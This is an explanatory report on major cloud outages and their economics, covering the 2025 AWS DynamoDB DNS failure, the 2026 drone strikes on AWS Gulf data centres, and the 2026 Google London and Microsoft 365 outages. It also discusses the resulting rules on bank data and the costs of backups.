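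In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explains how the Enactors avoid interfering with each other. An Enactor has to hold a lock before it can change a DNS entry. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the DynamoDB team needed a system that would still work when DynamoDB was down, so it put the locks in Route 53, with a separate one for each of DynamoDB's names. These names include one for newer internet addresses and one for customers who need a US government encryption standard.

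An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied, and then works through the names. On 19 October one Enactor was unusually slow and had to keep retrying. If the plans had numbers, the sequence might have looked like this:

1. The slow Enactor picks up plan 100, confirms that it is newer than plan 99, and falls behind.
2. The Planner goes on writing new plans and reaches plan 150.
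3. A faster Enactor applies plan 150 to every name, then starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
4. The slow Enactor reaches the regional name and writes plan 100 over plan 150. It made its check long ago, so nothing stops it.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 100, and with it every address behind the regional name.

Any program that looked up DynamoDB now got a valid reply with no addresses in it. Deleting the plan in use also left the entries in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. If the slow Enactor had repeated its check just before each change, it would not have written the old plan.

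Gergely, in *What caused the large AWS outage?*, a newsletter article for software engineers, asked why a clean-up would ever delete entries that were in use. Howard's talk answers part of this. According to Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog about software failures, the clean-up stops old plans from using up all the records that Route 53 allows. The slow Enactor's delays remain unexplained. The blog notes that every part involved, including the spare Enactors, the locks and the clean-up, was there to make the system more reliable. After the outage, AWS engineers built a mathematical model of the system and found that later changes had introduced the flaw, so modelling the original design would not have caught it.

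### The cascade

The engineers received so many alerts that they took fifteen minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. The DNS entries also identified each plan by a long random code, which Howard said was hard to work with late at night. By 12:38 AM the engineers knew the problem was in DynamoDB's DNS entries, which they restored at 2:25 AM. Customers reconnected over the next fifteen minutes, as their machines discarded the stored empty answers.

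By then EC2 was having problems. One of its control systems keeps a record called a lease for every physical server and has to renew it every few minutes using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually ran out. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, as AWS intends under its "static stability" rule. But EC2 can't start a new virtual machine on a server without a lease, so customers who tried to start one got errors reporting no capacity.

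When DynamoDB came back, the control system tried to restore all the leases in the region at once and got stuck. Suppose, for illustration, that it can restore 1,000 leases a minute, that each attempt expires after five minutes, and that 20,000 servers are waiting. Getting through them all would take 20 minutes, so after the first five, every attempt it reaches has already expired and goes back into the queue. The system is then fully busy but restores nothing, which engineers call congestive collapse. AWS had no procedure for this. After trying several other fixes, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 AM and began restarting the control machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease again.

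New virtual machines could now start, but many could not reach the network because the separate system that sends them their network settings had hours of changes to catch up on. That system did not return to normal speed until 10:36 AM.

The late settings then disrupted the load balancers that AWS rents to customers. A load balancer regularly tests the machines behind it and stops sending traffic to any that fail. New machines without network settings alternated between failing and passing the test, although nothing was wrong with them. The extra work slowed the testing system, and the delays triggered an automatic switch away from entire zones. Load balancers therefore lost healthy machines, and some applications had too few left to handle their traffic. At 9:36 AM engineers turned off the automatic switching, which returned the healthy machines to service.

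| Pacific time | Problem | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 PM–2:40 AM | Programs can't find DynamoDB | 2 h 52 min |
| 11:48 PM–5:28 AM | Physical servers lose their leases | 5 h 40 min |
| 5:28–10:36 AM | Network settings reach new machines late | 5 h 8 min |
| 5:30 AM–2:09 PM | Load-balancer tests are unreliable, or automatic switching is off | 8 h 39 min |
| 4:14 AM–1:50 PM | AWS limits requests for new machines | 9 h 36 min |
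| Until 2:20 PM | Services that run customers' programs in containers recover | |

The original fault lasted for only a fifth of the fourteen and a half hours. Some customers of Redshift, Amazon's database for analysing large amounts of data, waited even longer. Redshift automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. It started doing this during the outage, when it could not get new machines, and some databases were unusable until 4:05 AM on 21 October.

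### Several zones and other regions

In the earlier example, two independent zones were out together for only about half a minute a year. At that rate, they would take three centuries to accumulate as much downtime as DynamoDB had in this outage. DynamoDB stores its data in several zones, but programs in all of them look up the same regional name. AWS also uses one plan for the whole region, because this makes capacity much easier to manage. A teapot shop with a machine in each of two zones would have had both machines working, but neither could have reached the shop's orders.

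Zones did help in May 2026, when cooling failed in one data centre in the same region. AWS told customers to switch to other zones, and according to The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia*, this worked for those who had prepared. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had problems for several hours. Most affected systems took 21 and a half hours to recover, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026), so customers who waited for the zone to come back lost more time than in October.

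Most of the October damage stayed in Northern Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use the copies, although changes passed between them and Virginia late until 2:32 AM. But some AWS services elsewhere turned out to depend on Virginia:

- **Console sign-in.** Until 1:25 AM, customers who used their account's main password, or signed in through their own company's login system at AWS's general sign-in address, got errors in other regions too.
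- **Redshift credentials.** Until 1:20 AM, customers in every region could not query Redshift with ordinary AWS user accounts. A defect made Redshift ask a service in Virginia which groups a user belonged to. Customers with accounts inside the database itself had no trouble.
- **Support cases.** Until 2:40 AM, customers could not open a support case. The support site had moved to another region as planned. It would also have ignored its account-information system if that system had failed to respond. Instead the system returned wrong answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

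### Who lost service

DynamoDB failed at 7:48 a.m. London time on a Monday, and AWS declared the event over at 10:20 that night. ISPreview (2025), a British site about internet providers, listed Snapchat, Signal, Slack, Roblox, Fortnite and the tax authority, HMRC, among the affected services. Gergely adds Zoom, Duolingo and Eight Sleep mattresses, which stopped working because they are controlled through an internet service, and reports that officials had to interrupt a Premier League football match. Companies that used Statuspage to tell their customers about outages could not update their pages.

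Downdetector, a site where people report outages, received over 11 million reports about more than 2,500 companies that day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Information Age reported that 395 companies still had problems hours after the outage was supposedly over. By the end of the year, Downdetector's count of reports for the outage was over 17 million, compared with 3.9 million for a PlayStation outage and 3.3 million for one at Cloudflare, according to MobileSyrup's *YouTube, PlayStation top Downdetector's largest outages of 2025* (2025). In the United States and Canada, PlayStation (1.6 million) and YouTube (1.5 million) had more reports than AWS (1.2 million). But the North American figure for AWS may count only reports about AWS itself, because CBS News' *Here's what experts say the Amazon Web Services outage reveals* gives 3 million from American users.

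These counts reflect how many people noticed that an app had stopped, so they are a poor guide to cost. Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud outages for insurers, estimated direct losses to American companies at $500–650 million, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). Customers worldwide were spending that much on AWS every one and a half to two days at the time.

### The fixes, and earlier failures in the same region

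AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the flaw and add protection against wrong plans before turning them back on. It also said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove at a time, test the recovery of server leases at full scale, and slow incoming work when a queue gets long. These changes should make the same cascade much less likely, but they don't reduce the number of AWS services that need DynamoDB.

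Northern Virginia has a long record of such failures. AWS publishes a report after each major event, and 11 of the 18 on its list from 2011 to 2025 mention this region or its older name, US East. The region is AWS's oldest and busiest, so a fault there is more likely to be large enough for a report, and the count does not prove that the region is run worse than others.

In September 2015 DynamoDB failed. Its storage servers regularly contact a central service to get a list of the data they should hold. These lists had grown quickly because customers had adopted a new feature, and after a brief network fault many servers requested them at once. The responses arrived too late, the servers retried, and over half of all customer requests failed. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, engineers could not add capacity at first because the overloaded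 service did not respond to their requests.

In February 2017 an engineer working on S3's billing system mistyped a command and removed too many servers. AWS had to restart two of S3's main parts, which it had not done in its larger regions for many years, and the restart took longer than expected. For the first two hours AWS could not update its public status page because the update tool depended on S3, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017).

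The longest of these failures came in November 2020 at Kinesis, which handles streams of data. Each of its thousands of front-end servers kept a separate thread, or running task, for every other front-end server. When AWS added servers, every server needed more threads, and all of them exceeded their thread limits at about the same time. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) explains that engineers could restart only a few hundred servers an hour. Kinesis failed again for about seven hours in July 2024, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* (2024).

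In December 2021 an automatic change set off a surge of connections that overloaded AWS's internal network. Engineers lost their live monitoring data and had to work from logs. Customers could not open support cases for almost seven hours, according to AWS (2021). As in 2025, machines already running kept working, but customers had trouble starting new ones.

| Failure | Trigger | Time to recover | What else stopped working |
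|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB, 2015 | Brief network fault | about 5 hours | Engineers' controls |
| S3, 2017 | Mistyped command | over 4 hours | Status page |
| Kinesis, 2020 | Added servers | 17 hours | Usual tool for updating the status page |
| Internal network, 2021 | Automatic change of capacity | about 7 hours | Monitoring, support cases |
| DynamoDB, 2025 | Two Enactors out of step | 14 and a half hours | Support cases, some internal tools |

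The triggers were all small, routine events. Recovery took hours because a service that has grown for years restarts slowly, and the machines waiting for it overload it again. AWS responded several times by dividing services into separate parts, called cells, so that a fault stays within one. It promised this for DynamoDB's central service in 2015, S3 in 2017 and Kinesis in 2020, but the 2025 fault was in a plan that still covered the whole region.

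### A thousand firms, separately and together

Firms with their own servers have outages too, but most have them at different times. In November 2026 a hardware fault on JPMorgan's own machines delayed transactions at the bank, America's largest, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*. If 1,000 firms run their own servers and each is down for 10 hours a year at random, few are down at once. If another 1,000 firms rent from one provider and are all down for the same 4 hours, each has less downtime, but they all lose service together.

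| | Own servers | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime per firm | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| Total | 10,000 firm-hours | 4,000 firm-hours |
| Average number of firms down at any moment | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Time with more than ten firms down | about a second a year | 4 hours a year |

Four hours of downtime a year is a reasonable figure for AWS in Northern Virginia. Roman Siewko, a consultant, put its availability at 99.95% over the five years to October 2025, or 4.4 hours of downtime a year, according to InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025). For the last of those years, the figure was 99.84%, or 14 hours. The failures of 2020, 2021, 2024 and 2025 add up to about nine hours a year if counted at full length, but few customers were down for all of that time because each failure left many services running. The 10 hours a year for firms with their own servers is only an assumption.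 Joel Spolsky's office line did far worse in 2003, and a well-run firm with two data centres could do far better.

If each firm's outage affects only that firm, the timing does not matter and the shared provider is better. A company's payroll program or photo archive is no more useful to its staff because other companies' programs are working. The timing matters when people need several firms, or can choose between them:

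| What a person needs | Separate servers | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| One particular firm | 10 hours without service | 4 hours |
| All of three firms, such as a shop, a payment company and a courier | 30 hours | 4 hours |
| Any one of three firms, such as three pharmacies | a twentieth of a second | 4 hours |

In the middle row, it is better for outages at the three separate firms to overlap, because an order needs all three and fails whenever any of them is down. Overlapping outages are worse for the pharmacies' patients, who can walk to another pharmacy when one is down, but not when all three are.

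An hour of downtime can do more harm when services fail together than when they fail separately. Separate systems have 2.5 times as much downtime as the shared provider, so sharing is worse for society only if an hour of shared downtime does more than 2.5 times as much harm. That is unlikely for Duolingo or an internet-connected mattress, but quite likely for pharmacies, payments and emergency services, where people rely on being able to go elsewhere.

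The firms have little reason to care whether they fail together. If the teapot shop goes down alone, its customers buy from another shop. If all the shops go down together, many customers wait and buy the next day. A shop owner can reasonably prefer the shared provider for this reason, for its shorter outages, and because customers rarely blame the owner for an outage that is on the news.

Shared outages matter a great deal to insurers because the claims arrive all at once. Suppose an insurer pays $1,000 for each hour that a firm is down. Covering 1,000 firms that run their own servers costs it about $10 million every year. If 1,000 firms instead share a provider that fails for 20 hours once every five years, they cost the insurer only $4 million a year on average, but it owes the whole $20 million at once. If the failure comes in the first year, the insurer has collected $4 million in premiums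 and is $16 million short. Insuring another 1,000 customers of the same provider doubles the shortfall.

Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, model both claims that arrive separately and claims made by all of a provider's customers at once. They advise insurers to balance their customers among cloud providers, much as climate insurers avoid covering too many properties in one place. They also cite a 2022 study of banks and other financial firms, which found that cloud providers must be significantly more reliable than individual firms before renting from them makes the whole system safer.

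Firms may also be less independent than they look. *Icebergs in the Clouds*, a 2012 paper, gives the hypothetical example of an application that stores copies of its data with two companies in case one fails. Unknown to the application's owner, both companies buy their network connections from the same supplier, so when that supplier fails, the application can't reach either copy. Similarly, a shop with its own server may depend on a payment company that runs on AWS.

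### Running in more than one region

To keep working during the October 2025 outage, a firm needed a copy of its systems outside Northern Virginia. A second region is also the only protection within one provider's cloud against the physical loss of several zones, which happened to AWS in the Gulf in March 2026. Using a second region costs money and makes the software harder to write.

The firm with steady demand from the earlier calculation rents ten servers for $420,000 a year. A full duplicate in another region costs another $420,000, plus any charge for copying data between the two. A duplicate that avoids 4.4 hours of downtime a year is worth buying only if an hour of downtime costs the firm more than about $95,000. A cheaper arrangement keeps a current copy of the data in the second region with two servers running, and starts the other eight in an emergency. This costs $84,000 a year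 and is worth buying if an hour of downtime costs more than about $19,000. But it works only if the second region has eight servers free when many other firms may be asking for them, and if the firm can sign in. Some customers could not sign in to other regions during the first hour and a half of the outage.

The data is harder to duplicate than the servers. Writing each order in two regions before confirming it is much slower than writing it in two zones. A signal takes nearly 40 milliseconds to travel from Virginia to Oregon and back, even at the speed of light in optical fibre, and a busy shop may have to wait for several such trips per order. The shop can instead confirm each order first and copy it a moment later, as DynamoDB does by default for tables in several regions. The second region may then lack the latest orders when it takes over, and could sell the same item twice.

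Most firms can use a cheaper backup plan, such as taking orders by telephone. Lopez and Nkameni's model includes such a plan and the time a firm needs to recover after its provider does. For a firm that loses $10,000 an hour, a 15-hour outage followed by 4 hours of gradual recovery costs $170,000. If a backup plan starts after 5 hours and cuts the remaining losses by 60%, the same outage costs $98,000.

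A firm can also choose a different region. Gergely attributes Northern Virginia's popularity to its low prices and large capacity, and many firms probably have no other reason to be there. If the thousand firms split equally among four regions, and each region failed for 4 hours at a different time, the total downtime would still be 4,000 firm-hours, but no more than 250 firms would be down at once. The regions are not completely separate, however. A failure in Virginia left Redshift customers around the world unable to use their databases.

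## The 2026 strikes on AWS data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it came down nearby. The United States and Israel had recently attacked Iran, which was retaliating against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. The Uptime Institute, which assesses data centres, described the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscaler, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The software failure of October 2025 was over for most customers within a day, but six months after the drone strikes, AWS announced that some customers' data was permanently lost.

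### Damage and disruption

AWS first reported on its status page that "objects" had struck one of its UAE zones at about 4:30 p.m. local time and started a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. The fire department shut off the power, including the generators, while it put the fire out. The next day, AWS confirmed that drones had damaged the buildings and their power supply. In some places, the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

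The UAE region has three zones, and the strikes crippled two of them. The third kept working, but some services had trouble there too because they depended on the damaged zones. *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (w.media, 2026) reports that on 3 March at least 25 services were disrupted and 34 more were running poorly. The affected services included EC2, S3 and DynamoDB. The console, the website through which customers manage their machines, was also unreliable when many of them needed it to move their work elsewhere.

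Tom's Hardware lists the ride and delivery app Careem, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, and the data company Snowflake among the companies that reported disruption. Several of the UAE's largest banks, including Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, also had trouble with their apps or telephone services. The link between the banks' problems and AWS is less certain. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* described the link as unclear at the time, while Reuters cited an unnamed person who said the AWS outages had affected some banking operations.

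On 5 March the governor of the UAE's central bank said that banks were operating "without disruption nationwide" (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE banks and financial companies 'operating normally', Central Bank says*). This may have been true by then, because the banks restored their services quickly, according to Khaleej Times' *Cybersecurity* (2026).

### Iran's reasons for choosing data centres

Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because of such centres' role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the American military runs some of its work on AWS, including its use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for some intelligence tasks. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim.

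It is not known whether the strikes affected any military computing. Sean Gorman, an American air force contractor, said that sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States, although contractors' data might have been affected. If Gorman is right, Iran hit buildings that mostly served banks, shops and delivery firms because of military work that AWS does largely elsewhere. Tehran says it has the right to attack any site in the Middle East that the American military uses for strikes on Iran, according to NDTV's *Iran claims it attacked Amazon data centre in Bahrain*.

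A bank that rents from a hyperscaler therefore takes on a risk from the provider's other customers. It can't see who else uses the building, and it has no say in the provider's military contracts.

### From repair to permanent loss

AWS first estimated that restoring power and connections would take at least a day. By 4 March it was urging customers in the Middle East to "take action now to migrate those workloads to alternate AWS Regions", according to HostingAdvice's *AWS Warns Customers to Move Workloads After Drone Strikes*. Customers who could no longer reach their data had to restore it from backups kept elsewhere, if they had any.

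Iran struck an AWS site in Bahrain again on 1 April. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire there, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed the site as their first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms in the region. AWS lost a second Bahrain zone that month, which took its whole Bahrain region offline.

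At the end of April AWS warned that repairs would take several months, and it stopped billing customers in both regions. In July the Guards again said they had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain data centre, this time with missiles. AWS did not confirm the claim on its status page, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

On 15 September AWS announced that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively in" its Bahrain region. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes a similar statement about mec1-az2, one of the two UAE zones that the drones had crippled. AWS was still trying to recover data in the other two UAE zones, including the one that had kept working in March. It promised updates on the UAE within months and on Bahrain in early 2027.

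Most Bahrain customers had moved before the region went offline in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. AWS said it had tried every way of restoring the remaining customers' data. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that AWS has not published how much data was lost or how many customers lost it.

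### Why a second zone did not help

AWS said that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand". The design assumes that sites fail independently. The distance between zones helps against a flood or fire, but gives little protection against an enemy who finds a company's buildings and sends a drone to each.

An attack that can hit several zones at once makes losing more than one of them much more likely. If a region has three zones, each with an independent 1% chance of being destroyed by accident in any year, it loses two or more in the same year about once in 3,400 years. If the region instead faces a 1% yearly chance of an attack that destroys each zone with a probability of 70%, each zone is slightly safer, with a 0.7% yearly chance of destruction. But the region loses two or more zones about once in 128 years, 26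 times as often.

The Bahrain region lost two zones a month apart. Because this was a war, the first strike was a strong reason to expect another, and customers who moved in March were right to treat it as a warning. An ordinary fire in one zone would have barely changed the chances of losing a second.

Capacity was also a problem. The teapot shop with three zones saved money by giving each zone enough machines for half the shop's work. If it lost two zones, it could handle only half its customers. To survive on one, it would have to pay for three times the capacity it needed, and its data would still be in a region under attack.

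Some data had no second copy even within the region. AWS keeps virtual machine disks and Redshift databases in a single zone and leaves backups to the customer. A firm that ran one virtual machine in mec1-az2 and never copied its disk lost everything on it.

### What a copy in another region would have saved

AWS's customer guide *REL13-BP02 Use defined recovery strategies to meet the recovery objectives* describes four ways of using a second region and gives typical figures for each. The table adds a row for a firm with no copy elsewhere.

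| What the firm keeps in another region | Data lost | Time to get going again |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything that can't be recovered from the region | Until the firm rebuilds its systems |
| Backups only | The last few hours | Up to 24 hours |
| A live copy of the data, with most servers off | The last few minutes | Tens of minutes |
| A small working version of the whole system | The last few seconds | Minutes |
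| A full system that already serves customers | Almost none | Possibly none |

Storing a backup abroad is the cheapest arrangement and brings the biggest improvement. A shop with 500 gigabytes of orders and pictures would pay $12.50 a month for it, at an assumed 2.5 cents per gigabyte a month. With that backup, the shop would have lost a few hours of orders in March instead of its whole history. More elaborate arrangements mainly save time, and the costs of running in several regions rise steeply, as the calculations for the October 2025 outage showed.

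A live copy does not replace a backup, because if a fault or an attacker deletes the shop's orders, the deletion reaches the copy within seconds. AWS therefore advises customers to keep older versions as well.

### Laws that keep data in the country

Many firms could have kept a copy of their data abroad but did not, whereas banks in the UAE faced a legal obstacle. Under the Central Bank of the UAE's *Article 6* (2021), a bank must always keep its master record, including all confidential customer data, inside the country. It may share that data abroad only with the central bank's approval and the customer's prior written consent, so sending a full copy would require consent from every customer.

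AWS has only one region in the UAE. In its guide, AWS tells customers who must keep their data in a country with one region that a second region will not suit them, and that several zones give good protection against most disasters. A bank that followed both the law and this advice would have kept all its copies in one region, where the strikes crippled two of the three zones. It could have kept another copy in the UAE with a different provider or on its own machines, but the same drones could have reached those too.

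Regulators impose such rules because they want to be able to inspect a bank's records at any time, and because a foreign court may order access to data held abroad. The 2021 rules require customers to acknowledge this possibility in writing. War is another reason to keep records at home, because a bank needs working cables to reach a copy abroad. Seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea, and Kahn reports that Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz and threats from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had put both routes in conflict zones at once. Banks in the Gulf therefore need a copy at home in case the cables fail, as well as one abroad in case local data centres are damaged.

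Within days, the UAE central bank relaxed its rules by issuing short-term permissions for banks to move some data to foreign data centres, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), which found no similar change elsewhere in the Gulf. Banking executives told Unlock Blockchain, a trade news site, that the central bank was deciding case by case and had made no permanent change. According to Rasheed's *New UAE Central Bank rules target outages, fraud and cyberattacks* (2026), a new regulation on operational risk took effect on 14 September, the day before AWS announced the permanent losses. It makes banks test whether they can keep working through severe disruption, but still requires the master record to stay in the UAE (Pinsent Masons, *UAE financial institutions face tougher resilience and outsourcing requirements under new rules*).

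Ukraine changed its rules earlier in its war. Most government data had to stay on servers in the country until parliament amended the law in February 2022, the month of Russia's full invasion, according to Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). The central bank also let banks store customer data abroad. PrivatBank, which serves 40% of the population, then moved 270 applications and four petabytes of data from 3,500 servers in Ukraine to the cloud in under 45 days, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future*. Amazon was selling the service, so it had an interest in presenting the move favourably. Retail Banker International's *PrivatBank moves data to EU* reports that the move disrupted some of the bank's services.

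Even at PrivatBank's pace, a bank in the Gulf could not have moved its data in time. A bank in Bahrain that began moving on 1 March had 31 days before the April strike. A bank whose only copies were in the two damaged UAE zones may have had no time, because it may not have been able to read its data. Permission to keep a copy abroad is most useful before a war, when a bank has time to copy all its records and can then send only the changes.

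### Large sites as targets and large providers as refuges

Data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Their fences and cameras are meant to stop people on the ground, but much of their essential equipment, such as cooling units and diesel generators, stands in the open. An attacker can shut down a data centre by destroying some of its cooling units, without hitting any servers. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested that sites in the Middle East might need missile defences.

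An attack on a data centre is more rewarding when many companies depend on it. If Careem, Hubpay, Alaan and the other affected companies had each run their own servers in separate buildings, Iran would have had to find and hit every building to cause the same immediate disruption, and few of them would have been worth attacking.

However, scattered sites are not safe for long in a country under bombardment. PrivatBank had servers in several parts of Ukraine and moved them because it feared losing them. A local hosting company with one building in Bahrain would have had nowhere else to put its customers. Three of AWS's 39 regions are in the Middle East, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). If the two damaged regions were of average size, spreading their customers evenly over the other 37 would add about 5% to the load on each. The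 average increase would probably be smaller, because the Gulf regions are likely to be smaller than average, but many customers would choose the same few nearby regions, where the load would rise more.

A large provider therefore offers good protection to customers who have a copy of their data that they can move to its other sites. Customers without a copy depended on the same buildings as everyone else in the region, and gained little from AWS's sites on other continents.

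UAE officials are considering splitting a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus among several sites and putting parts of it underground or behind blast-resistant walls. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity, but more than a year after the announcement no lease had been signed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Splitting the campus may not reduce efficiency much, if James Hamilton was right that enlarging an already very large data centre saves little. Building underground would cost more, and neither measure would protect the power lines and cables that every site needs.

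## The London and Microsoft 365 outages of 2026, and the supervision of banks' cloud providers

On the morning of 20 October 2026, an underground cable failed outside a Google data centre in London. Customers of the digital bank Revolut could not pay by card, and courts across England and Wales lost the video system they use for remote hearings. Three weeks later Microsoft 365, the office software that includes Outlook email and Teams, failed around the world for about a day. British financial regulators had gained the power to supervise Google and Microsoft directly that July, and the London outage was their first big test of it.

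### The generators that did not start

The failure began in europe-west2-b, one of three zones in Google's London region. According to Google Cloud's incident report (2026), the building has two mains feeds, A and B, a standby mains connection that staff switch on by hand, diesel generators, and batteries that last about five minutes. A generator test on 14 October had found problems on feed B, so engineers opened its circuit breaker to make repairs, which left the building on feed A alone.

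Feed A failed at 6:53 a.m., and an automatic controller should have started the generators. It first checked whether either feed had voltage, but its sensors were on the supply side of the breakers, where feed B was still live even though its breaker was open. The controller therefore registered a healthy supply when no mains power was reaching the computers. The backup controller ran the same program and used the same sensors, so it gave the same wrong result.

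Staff tried to transfer the building to another supply remotely, and the controller blocked that too. They then started switching to the standby connection by hand, but the batteries ran out at about 7:00, before they finished.

The data halls had power again by 8:20, but most customers' virtual machines were not working until 13:08. Restoring them took this long because thousands of storage devices had stopped without shutting down properly, and Google's engineers let the devices recover before restarting anything that might damage the data. The power cut took up about a fifth of the outage's six hours and eight minutes, a similar share to the original fault in AWS's outage a year earlier.

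Google's figure runs from when the batteries failed until 99.5% of virtual machines were healthy. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *UK power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupts Revolut banking* (2026), also gives six hours. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* gives about eight, ending around the time Google closed the incident at 3 p.m.

### Banks, courts and a vegetable-box company

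Revolut, which has about 13 million customers in Britain, was among the worst affected. Its customers had trouble paying by card, withdrawing cash and making transfers, and its services were still partly degraded at 5 p.m., according to *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026). HSBC customers also had trouble with online services, as did customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, which belong to one group.

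The courts service confirmed that the outage affected its Cloud Video Platform. The Criminal Bar Association warned that barristers "cannot proceed with trials and other hearings", according to Geo News' *Google Cloud outage* (2026). Defendants in custody also appear over this system, and its failure probably delayed several hearings. In Preston, a family firm that delivers fruit and vegetables could not download orders from its website (IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?*, 2026).

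Many lists of affected organisations are longer and include Royal Mail, the courier DPD and the property site Rightmove. Those names come largely from Downdetector, whose users may not know what caused a problem. The Indian Express' *Google Cloud outage triggers service disruptions across UK banks and websites* (2026) noted that day that nobody had confirmed the link to Google Cloud in every case, though the budgeting app Emma did blame Google Cloud.

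### Why the other two zones did not take over

Customers who kept everything in europe-west2-b lost service when the zone lost power, which Google considers normal for anything that runs in a single zone. But some customers who had paid for copies in several zones also lost service. Google attributed this in general terms to a sudden surge of demand in the other two zones and to control planes that depended on machines in the failed zone.

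Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three zones has room for 100 units of work and is 80% full. If one zone fails, its 80 units have to move to the other two, which have only 40 spare units between them, so half of the work has nowhere to go. All of it fits only if the zones are normally no more than two-thirds full, and keeping that much room free costs a provider money every day. Google didn't publish how full its zones were, but it said that some customers' attempts to move failed for lack of capacity. Customers who already had enough machines running in another zone did not have to compete for new ones.

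Other failures had more particular causes:

- **Databases on shared disks.** Google offers a disk that keeps the same data in two zones. The zone failed in an unusual order, which the disk's failure detection did not recognise, so some databases that relied on such disks could not switch over. Most recovered by 9:00, after the power came back, and the last ones at 19:00.
- **Late warnings.** AlloyDB, another database service, waited up to 95 minutes for the signal to switch.
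- **Copies in the wrong place.** Apigee X, which manages the connections between companies' programs, keeps three copies of its data and needs two of them to agree. The copies should be in three different zones, but a scheduling error had put two of them in europe-west2-b for some customers. The one copy left could not form a majority, and the service returned errors for over seven hours.

Bigtable, a third database service, switched customers who had set up copies in other zones to those zones, as designed.

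Google named no customers in its report, and it is not known which of these faults, if any, stopped Revolut. The bank may have had too few machines in the other zones, or it may have done everything right but relied on a Google service that failed to switch. Neely contrasts Revolut with Monzo, another British digital bank, which has built a completely separate backup bank. London is Google's only region in the UK, so a bank that wants a second Google region has to send its data abroad, as banks in the Gulf did after the drone strikes.

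### Microsoft 365 in November

A bug that had done no harm for three months caused the Microsoft outage. It was in an update that Microsoft began installing in July 2026 on its gateways, the servers that first receive requests to Microsoft 365 and pass them to the right service. Under heavy load, the update could cause lock contention, in which many tasks wait for the same shared resource, until a server ran out of memory and processing power. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Microsoft's tests missed this because they focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the problem is worse on newer machines with more cores.

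On 12 November, three ordinary conditions coincided. At 01:07 UTC, an automatic system moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that also serves Exchange Online, which holds companies' email. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service, and 15 hours after the move, North American traffic reached its daily peak. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before. The final version, *Post Incident Report* (2026), attributes it to planned maintenance and adds that the three conditions together would have been harmless without the bug.

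The servers then failed one after another. If 100 servers normally share the work and 14 are missing, each of the other 86 does 16% more than usual. If 20 of those crash, the remaining 66 each do 52% more than usual, which makes further crashes more likely. Within two hours more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding, a figure that El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives for North America. Microsoft divides the gateway into regions and thousands of smaller units to contain such failures, but this did not work "due to a separate issue". Microsoft had not described that issue when iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* appeared.

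As at AWS in 2025, recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it returned. The faulty change was months old, so Microsoft could not simply undo its latest one. Its engineers instead wrote a new update and applied it in batches, taking each server out of service, restarting it, installing the update, restarting it again and putting it back. According to internal memos seen by Reuters, the engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats and struggled to understand what was happening (Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*).

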